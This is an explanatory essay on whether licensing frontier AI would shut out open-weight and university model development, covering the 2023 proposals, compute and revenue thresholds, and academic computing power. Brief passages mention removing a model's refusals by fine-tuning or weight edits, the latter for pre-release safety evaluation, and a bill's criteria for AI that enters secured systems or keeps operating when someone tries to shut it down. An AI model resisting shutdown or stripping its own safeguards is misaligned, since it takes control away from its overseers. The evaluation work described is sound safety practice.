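# Would Licensing Frontier AI Shut Out Open-Weight and Academic Model Development?

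## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Frontier AI licensing is a proposal to require developers to get a public authority's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommended it to the United States Senate in May 2023, and a group of researchers set it out in more detail that July. Critics replied that such a law would eliminate powerful models that anyone can download, harm university research, and leave the technology with the few companies that sell access to it from their own servers.

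The strongest argument for the claim is that a regulator who licenses a model wants some assurance about what happens after release, and a developer who publishes the model cannot give it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Publishing the model removes these controls immediately, because every downloader has a complete copy and can alter it. The regulator must either waive the assurance, which makes the licence rather pointless, or insist on it, which means nobody can lawfully publish a powerful model.

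That argument concerns foreclosure, the shutting out of a kind of development. A law can foreclose open release by prohibiting it outright, by allowing it only on conditions that a published model cannot meet, or by leaving it lawful and feasible but so expensive, or so exposed to lawsuits, that developers decide against it. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), makes all three charges. It argues that bills in Congress would criminalise uploading and even downloading open models, that closed developers can comply with licensing more easily, and that thresholds leave open developers facing "uncertain and indeterminate liability".

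Each charge needs its own kind of evidence. A reader can check for prohibition in the text of the bill. The wording that AI Frontiers quotes would let low-risk frontier models "be licensed for open-source deployment", so even that ban would apply only to models that an authority judged riskier. Whether a published model can meet a condition is partly an engineering question. Deterrence is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about why people did not do something, and developers hold models back for other reasons too. In 2025, with no American licensing law in force, Meta delayed its largest open model and OpenAI published an open model weaker than its best. A fall in open releases after a licensing law passed would not alone show that the law had caused it.

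### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model is a very large calculation. A program converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and converts the result back into text. Training is the process that sets the weights. Training the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished model costs vastly less. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

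Legal 500's survey for lawyers, *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), finds no single accepted definition of "open" but draws a useful distinction between open-weight and open-source models. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, though its training data and code may stay private. An open-source model, in the stricter sense, also comes with enough code and information about the data for others to study and rebuild it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access through its own service. Most participants in the 2023 debate used "open source" for both kinds of open model, and their arguments nearly always concern the weights.

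Publishing a model's weights lets people do things that a paid service does not. Users can run the model on their own machines without showing their data to its developer. Researchers can examine its internals. Anyone can train it further on new material (fine-tuning) and publish the result as a derivative model. By August 2025, AI Frontiers reports, developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of the French company Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Users can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, "sometimes with trivial ease", as the commentary concedes.

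A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites in violation of the terms of access, and Meta could not delete the copies on other people's computers. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can patch the model or withdraw it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same point, that publication ends the developer's control and any later restriction has to act on something other than the weights.

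### Licensing and the rules that resemble it

Licensing here means a legal rule that forbids training, releasing or operating a model until a public authority permits it. (Copyright licences such as Apache 2.0, under which many developers publish their models, are a separate matter.) A government can license a company once, as it licenses a bank, or it can require permission before each model is released, much as it does for new drugs. The second approach is called pre-approval. People often call several weaker rules licensing too, but they differ in who decides whether a model is released.

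| Rule | What the developer must do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Tell an authority about a model or a training run | The developer |
| Transparency duty | Publish safety policies, test results or incidents | The developer |
| Mandatory testing | Have the model tested and record the findings | The developer, unless the law sets a pass mark |
| Liability | Pay for harm when a court holds it responsible | The developer, at its own financial risk |
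| Standards with penalties | Follow set rules or face fines and orders afterwards | The developer at first; the authority can step in later |
| Licensing | Obtain permission beforehand | The authority |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in 2026, belongs in the upper rows. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, lists its core as public safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, none of which requires an official's consent. AI Frontiers opposes licensing but would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release, as long as the developer then makes and documents its own decision. Testing becomes licensing when the law sets a passing score and forbids the release of models that fall below it.

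Consent can also matter where no statute requires it. The Trump administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which may give officials access for up to 30 days, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). If developers came to treat the end of such a review as permission to release, the framework would become de facto licensing. Only their behavior would show whether this had happened, because the framework's text would be the same either way.

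The weaker rules can still harm open developers, even though they are not licences. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, has argued in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that if the makers of general-purpose tools were held liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would be able to make them. Liability could deter developers in this way without any licence, so the argument counts against licensing only to the extent that a licence adds to their costs or legal risk.

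A licence could also, in principle, apply to uses of AI, to models, or to the large companies that develop them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a debate between people who would regulate uses and people who would regulate models, and propose regulating the large companies instead. The choice matters a great deal for a university laboratory, which may fall outside a rule for large companies even where a rule for models would cover it.

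### The proposal of 2023

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush transcript of the hearing, which a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held on 16 May 2023. Altman asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment. He said he had in mind what might come on the way to artificial general intelligence, not the models of the day.

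Open models came up when Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw its line. Altman answered that the easiest measure was training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but he preferred a line based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted the law to leave alone open-source developers, individual researchers and start-ups whose models fell below the line, and he told another senator that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not say what should happen to an open model above the line, which is the case the critics care about.

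Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, favoured a review like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer must show that benefits outweigh harms, but he also warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses, but when a senator pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed their own licensing framework later that year. Altman moved away from the idea, and by May 2025 he was telling senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported.

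*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fuller case for licensing. The white paper has 24 listed contributors from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because the rules have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

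Anderljung and colleagues argue that oversight must begin before release, for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, in training or after release, so rules for known risky uses may not cover them. Safeguards on a deployed model often fail against a determined user. And capabilities spread quickly, through open publication, imitation or theft, to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach. They propose three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. Licensing, the strictest of several options for the third, requires developers to get permission before they act, instead of penalising them with fines or public censure after a breach.

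The proposal distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. The deployment licence would resemble drug approval: the developer would show that it meets the standards and keep the licence for as long as it complies. The development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and because a company may use a model internally on a scale that makes development hard to distinguish from deployment. To get one, a developer might have to protect its weights against theft and assess risks before a training run begins. The proposal's precedents are experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them, and dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register and accept inspections.

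The effect on open release depends largely on how the proposed standards would sort models by assessed risk. If assessors found no severe risk, even allowing for later improvements, frontier rules would add no restriction, and the developer could presumably publish the weights. If notable uncertainty remained, the proposal includes limits on passing weights to high-risk parties and a period of monitoring, perhaps 12 months. A model with some severe risks but safe uses might require identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning, which assume the developer has not released the weights. Under the proposal, a model with severe risks that nobody could reliably reduce should not be released at all, open or closed.

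So the paper contains no general ban on publishing weights, but it does contain conditions of the kind critics have in mind. It says developers should be able to withdraw a deployed model at short notice, "for example by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". It calls open release an important public good that allows academic research on larger models than would otherwise be practical, and compares a delay to keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has repaired it. The comparison is imperfect because the secrecy around a software flaw can end when the patch is ready, and there is no comparable event after which a regulator would know that a model's weights are safe to publish.

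The paper's case for licensing is also more qualified than its opponents tend to acknowledge. It supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities and where other methods look inadequate, and it says licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. It suggests subsidies for smaller developers, accepts that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and calls on lawmakers to actively resist that tendency.

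### The replies

Howard, who is thanked in the white paper for his feedback, answered it on 10 July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which began as a critical review. Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against harmful use, just as nobody can guarantee a computer or a pen. He says a developer can come close only by keeping the model itself from the public and offering a narrow service instead. An open model could therefore never match the assurances of an approved closed one, even if it were built from the same data in the same way. He calls the white paper's safety guarantees "incompatible with open source frontier models".

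His larger worry is that licensing would concentrate power. People inside the licensed companies would have the full model while everyone else had restricted access, and if AI became as strong as the advocates of licensing fear, that gap would be dangerous. Governments and rich firms would train their own models, others would steal them, and the licensing board would become perhaps the most powerful body in the world. Howard grants that if progress levelled off, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and give incumbents some advantage. He would regulate risky applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and leave development unrestricted because, he argues, a model harms nobody until somebody uses it.

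Howard and the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues both start from the fact that weights are easy to copy. Anderljung and colleagues infer that control must come before release, because afterwards it is too late. Howard thinks control will fail anyway, since the weights will leak and the secrecy will mostly burden honest people. Which inference is better depends on how well companies can guard their weights and how much harm a delay prevents, and neither text includes measurements of either.

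A broader group answered later in 2023 with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which drew more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories included two prominent machine learning researchers, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Andrew Ng of the investment firm AI Fund. The statement acknowledges that open models carry risks, but it denies that proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm and says that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It also warns that hastily adopting the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. It never mentions licensing, and its signatories say they disagree about how developers should release open models. The statement is strong evidence of broad support for openness, but it doesn't show that all its signatories thought every possible licence would be fatal to open models.

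Few AI companies openly support banning open-weight models outright. In July 2026, much of the industry signed a letter against restricting open weights. Anthropic, which develops closed models, had not signed but also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that the company merely wanted to ban whatever made such models good. His objection shifts the dispute from whether to ban open-weight models to what conditions to place on them.

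Whether a particular law would foreclose open models therefore depends on its details. Altman and the white paper both meant to leave smaller models alone, so the claim covers only models above the size threshold a legislature sets. The law's requirements matter as much, because an open developer can submit a model for testing before release but cannot promise to recall it afterwards. The standard for judging applications matters too. An official who asks whether a model could ever help a criminal will refuse almost every application, while one who asks what it adds to the tools criminals already have may refuse far fewer. Finally, a legislature can exempt universities or some open releases, but it would then have to accept whatever risk the exempted models carry.

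## Which models a licensing threshold would catch

Developers need to know whether a licensing law for dangerous models applies to them, preferably before they spend money on training. But Anderljung and colleagues concede, in an appendix on legal definitions, that no rigorous method can predict whether a planned model will have dangerous abilities, and that none of the definitions they considered seems fully satisfying. Lawmakers therefore use substitutes: training compute, training cost, the developer's revenue or research spending, the results of capability tests, or an official decision that names a model. All of these catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but their errors differ in ways that matter to developers who publish weights.

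### Training compute

Most proposals base the threshold on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A developer can calculate this number from its own plans, and an official can check it without judging how capable the model is. Anderljung and colleagues add that computing power is so expensive that a developer above a high threshold can probably afford to comply. Training compute is only statistically related to danger. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but better data or a better algorithm can make up for less compute.

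The usual estimate is a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weight takes about four more.

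Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), but only about 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold that American proposals generally use.

Many newer open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the weights into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. N in the formula should therefore be the active parameters, the ones used for each token, and not the total. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The compute is then about 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the European line.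 Using the total parameters would give 9.3 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model close to the American line.

Moonshot's 2026 model is harder to classify. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, with 16 of 896 experts selected for each token. Training it on more than about 16 trillion tokens would take over 10²⁵ FLOP, while the 15.5 trillion tokens used for K2 would leave it just below that. Whether K3 needed a licence under a 10²⁵ rule could therefore depend on a few per cent more text. K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese company, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and would reach the two thresholds at roughly 34 trillion and 340 trillion tokens.

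These estimates cover only the main training run, but developers now also do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. Outsiders often lack the figures needed to make an estimate. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of compute thresholds, points out that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose how much compute they used. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters from its files, but the files do not show how many tokens it was trained on, so a regulator would have to ask the developer.

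Anderljung and colleagues saw that a developer could publish a model trained just below the threshold and someone else could then train it past the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for publishing models that used one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶, those requirements would start at 10²⁵, which would cover Llama 3.1 405B, or at 10²⁴, which would also cover Kimi K2. The requirements need not include a licence, but a developer who looks only at the licensing threshold could badly underestimate how far below it the rules apply.

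The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording leaves unclear whether a start-up that fine-tunes another developer's very large open model must count the compute used to train the original. If it must, a group with very little computing power of its own could become a "frontier developer", because the bill's lowest tier has no minimum revenue or spending. Counting only a company's own training seems to me the more sensible policy, but the bill should specify which reading applies.

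### Cost, revenue and spending

A cost threshold measures a training run in dollars instead of operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million. The two were close at the time, since Anderljung and colleagues had estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. But the same number of operations costs less as chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a chip's price stayed the same, a $100 million training run would cost about $22 million three years later. A rule that requires a run to exceed both thresholds would exempt its developer, even though the run still exceeded the compute threshold.

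A cost limit also exempts anyone who finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. It leaves room for argument about which costs count, too, so a statute has to specify them. DeepSeek, for example, reported about $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded the earlier research and experiments.

Thresholds based on revenue or research spending measure the developer instead of the model. They protect small companies more directly than a compute threshold does, and they still do so when compute gets cheaper. But a developer that gives away its main product may have little revenue, so a revenue threshold can exempt a very large open-weight laboratory that a spending threshold would catch.

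Coverage also depends on whether a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests or only one. Anthropic's proposed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers of models above 10²⁵ operations if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with no sales would therefore meet the financial test if its backers funded a large enough research budget. In the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have both gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the requirements are more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. A foundation funded by donations that don't count as gross revenue could stay out of both upper tiers, however much it spent. The bill counts affiliates' money, so a small research team inside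 a giant company would not be exempt.

### Capability tests and named models

A capability test comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to control. But officials cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a licence to train one would have to rest on a forecast. Lawmakers would also have to decide who writes the list of dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought an expert regulator could keep such a list up to date, but warned of "regulatory creep" if the regulator kept expanding it.

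A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 shows how far a capability definition could extend. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and continue operating when a person tries to shut it down. A fairly small model that a university built for security research might meet the second criterion. Whether the bill would cover that model depends on whether a model has to meet all of the criteria or only some, but a capability test does not in itself exempt small developers.

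Anderljung and colleagues also describe a version of the threshold that would exempt more models over time. Regulators would exempt every model expected to perform worse than the most capable model already shown to be safe, so open developers would benefit whenever testers cleared a stronger model. But a new model can use less compute than the cleared one and still be more dangerous if its data or algorithm is better, so regulators would have to work out which differences were trivial.

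Finally, a government can name a specific model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Designation covers exactly the models officials have in mind and needs no formula, so developers cannot tell in advance whether their models will be next. Such an order also depends on the developer controlling access, so it would have little effect on an open-weight model unless officials named the model before its release.

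### The main lines compared

Most of the rules below are not licensing laws, but a licensing law would need a similar threshold. The last column considers only size, not whether a law would reach a foreign company. "Possible" means the model crosses the threshold if its developer used more tokens than the amounts calculated above.

| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Money limits | Open-weight developers above the lines |
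|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | None | None on the figures above |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | None on the figures above |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | None | Meta; Moonshot and DeepSeek possible |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, 2025 (withdrawn) | 10²⁶ | None | None; published weights exempt |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Upper tier: revenue above $500 million a year | None on the figures above |
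| Utah HB 286, 2026 (failed) | 10²⁶ | Upper tier: revenue of at least $500 million a year | None on the figures above |
| Anthropic's framework, 2026 | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research above $1 billion a year | Meta; Moonshot and DeepSeek possible if they also meet a money limit |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 (bill) | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months. Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | None on the figures above |

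The figures for Utah come from Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Meta is in the table because of Llama 3.1 405B, an older model to which a law might not apply retroactively. A company may also count as a covered developer because of its larger closed models, even though its open model is below the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put the most advanced models of its time between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The European threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered models that already existed, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ was aimed at the next generation. The difference still matters for open developers in 2026. On the figures worked out here, a licence requirement at 10²⁶ would cover none of these open-weight models, while one at 10²⁵ would cover at least Meta's and perhaps the leading Chinese ones.

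### How a fixed line ages

A compute threshold that catches two models in one year may catch dozens a few years later. Kumar and Manning report estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and 2 exceeded 10²⁶. To forecast totals for the end of 2028, they assumed that the world's AI computing power would grow about fourfold each year. They assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

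The forecast counts models, not companies, and one company can release several. It includes models available only in China, where neither American nor European rules would apply, and omits companies that modify other people's models. Its data come from a list of notable models, so it probably undercounts less prominent ones. Still, even the bottom of the range for 10²⁶ is more than twenty times the number in April 2025, so a threshold that seemed to exempt all but a few very large companies would no longer do so.

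Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If a law covered only models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, their median forecast is that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep smaller open developers from gradually falling under the law. But a model does not become less dangerous when someone trains a larger one, and under this rule new models of the same size could stop needing a licence without anyone having shown them to be safe.

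A compute threshold may also miss capable models, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same ability each year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model performs on a par with the company's earlier V4-Pro. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and the new model uses at most 16 billion. Each training token therefore takes about a third as much compute or less, though the saving over the whole run depends on how many tokens the company used. The comparison comes from DeepSeek's own tests, which measure knowledge, reasoning and coding rather than danger. Still, a threshold is supposed to stand in for capability, and these two models have similar capability but very different compute per token. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

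Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the connection between training compute and ability, because the new model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one. In July 2026 senior American officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* cautioned that nobody knew how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work. If much of it did, K3's operation count understates its ability.

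One remedy, suggested by Anderljung and colleagues, is to lower the threshold by a formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to catch the same ability, and Llama 3.1 405B would then be at about three times the threshold. Meta trained Llama with the older methods, so it would be no more capable than before. A falling threshold would be hardest on developers who use compute inefficiently, which could easily include new entrants and academic consortia.

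Anthropic prefers to keep the option of a capability threshold, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. A capability threshold would cover efficient and distilled models more directly, but small developers would lose the certainty of a numerical threshold. A law could keep its revenue and spending limits alongside the capability test, but this would exempt all small developers from the licence requirement, including any whose model was dangerous.

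### Whether thresholds come down

Critics of licensing fear that regulators will later lower a high threshold. thezvi describes an early critic of the FRONTIER Act who saw no immediate threat to open models but condemned the bill because "the regulator could move the thresholds". He answers that no bill can address catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials later decide.

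The July text of the bill allows the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, which largely rules out the move the critics had in mind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the power in the same way. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and give 180 days' notice of a change. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office, by contrast, can move its threshold in either direction, as the American export authorities could under the Diffusion Framework.

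Legislators can change the numbers, and this proposal's drafting history gives the critics some support. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June discussion draft put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Seven weeks later, the bill's "large" tier began at $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year. The bill also added a requirement of $1 billion in AI spending, so the change mainly affects laboratories that spend heavily and sell little, which could well include an open-weight developer. The threshold for the strictest duty rose, however. The June draft required licensed outside auditors for all large developers, whereas the July bill requires licensed evaluators only for the very large tier.

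An earlier Anthropic proposal, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, set thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's 2026 framework raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. In November Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on that framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

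The American compute threshold has barely changed. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as the cutoff for a possible blanket exemption that would spare small and academic developers, and the same number appears in that year's executive order, the California and Utah texts, and the FRONTIER Act. This record is short and consists mostly of bills that never became law, so it is weak evidence of what a regulator with licensing power would do after a serious accident. It does count against the idea that thresholds steadily fall. However, if a rule only lets thresholds rise and a model trained with 10²⁵ operations turned out to help people make biological weapons, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law.

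## What university researchers train themselves and what they borrow

A licensing law could affect university research by requiring universities to get a licence for some models they train themselves, or by leading companies to withhold weights that university researchers would have used. Anyone can check the first effect by comparing academic training runs with the proposed thresholds. The second is harder to measure because it involves experiments that researchers would not get to run.

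### The largest academic models

Only a few universities and non-profit institutes train large language models from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has published its OLMo models since February 2024 with their training data and code, which makes them open-source in the strict sense. The largest model of the third generation, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.2% of 10²⁶.

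A Swiss public project has gone further. In September 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that the training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. For the 2026 version, the team continued training from the old weights on about 2 trillion more tokens, now including images and audio. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* how many operations and tokens each GPU handled per second. Dividing operations by tokens, then multiplying by the 2 trillion added tokens, gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for the extra training.

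*Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on open-source search agents, mentions another project that was training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters in October 2026. Only 23 billion of those parameters are active for each token, so the model uses much less compute than Apertus.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
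| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12% | 1.2% |
| Model described in *Project Greenhouse* (in training) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 67% | 6.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026), both rounds of training | 70 billion | about 17 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 78% | 7.8% |
| For comparison: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

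None of these academic models would need a licence under a 10²⁶ or even a 10²⁵ rule, though Apertus is fairly close to the lower threshold. If a law adds up all the training a developer has given a model, as the FRONTIER Act does, training on about 5 trillion more tokens would take Apertus past 10²⁵.

Reaching 10²⁶ operations would be much harder. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the original 70B run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, allowing for overheads. At the same pace, 10²⁵ operations would take about four and a half months and 10²⁶ more than three and a half years. The Swiss centre's Alps supercomputer, one of the ten most powerful in the world, has 10,752 GPUs. Using all of them would cut the 10²⁶ run to about 17 months, if no efficiency were lost and nobody else used the machine during that time.

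These times will fall as chips improve. At the 1.65-fold yearly gain that Kumar and Manning use, a machine with the same number of GPUs bought three years later could finish the run in under four months. So a fixed 10²⁶ threshold alone could cover a national university consortium within several years, though a rule limited to developers that also have large revenue or a billion-dollar research budget probably would not.

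The typical university laboratory has far too little computing power to reach either threshold. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. They typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or sometimes weeks. Of the respondents, 85% had no money for cloud computing, and 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Eight A100 GPUs, a common data-centre model, running for a month at their full rated speed would perform about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, less than one fifteen-thousandth of 10²⁶. The survey was small, the team recruited respondents by word of mouth and social media, and hardware has improved since. But even if the survey understated academic computing power a hundredfold, the typical laboratory would still be far below both thresholds. A workshop report for the US National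 Science Foundation, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), similarly says that few researchers require hundreds of GPUs for weeks and many require four to eight.

Such a laboratory could still cross 10²⁵ by adapting Llama 3.1 405B if a law counted the compute used to train the original model. The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether it counts that compute.

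James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that universities should go beyond their current work and build leading-edge systems themselves. If someone funded that plan, a frontier licence requirement would apply to it. So far, money has been the bigger obstacle. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that Europe divided its public computing resources among so many national-language models that no project had enough to build a frontier one.

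### Research on borrowed weights

Much university research on AI starts from weights that somebody else trained. With the weights, a researcher can record the numbers passing between a model's layers as it processes a sentence, change some of them, and see how the output changes. This is the basic method of interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some work on interpretability and on alignment (making models behave as intended) needs this direct access, which a company's ordinary service doesn't provide. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops models itself, but the technical point doesn't depend on its interests.

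Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus was making things up. The probes worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but failed at first on Apertus. The researchers traced the failure to internal values that grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers, and the probes worked after a correction. The diagnosis required the weights of both Llama and the Swiss universities' Apertus.

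The second example is a safety test. Before releasing version 1.5, the Apertus team edited each candidate model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse requests, and gave the edited versions to outside evaluators. The evaluators could then measure what the model could do with its safeguards removed. An evaluator who can only send questions to a company's service often gets a refusal and learns little about what the model can do.

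In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) collected 522,248 papers that cite any of 1,629 models. They used a language model to classify each citation as a mention, use or customisation of the cited model, then corrected for the classifier's errors. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Customisation made up 40% of the adoptions of open models and 18% of the adoptions of closed ones. But use of closed models grew much faster from 2020 to 2023, by 423% a year against 24% for open models.

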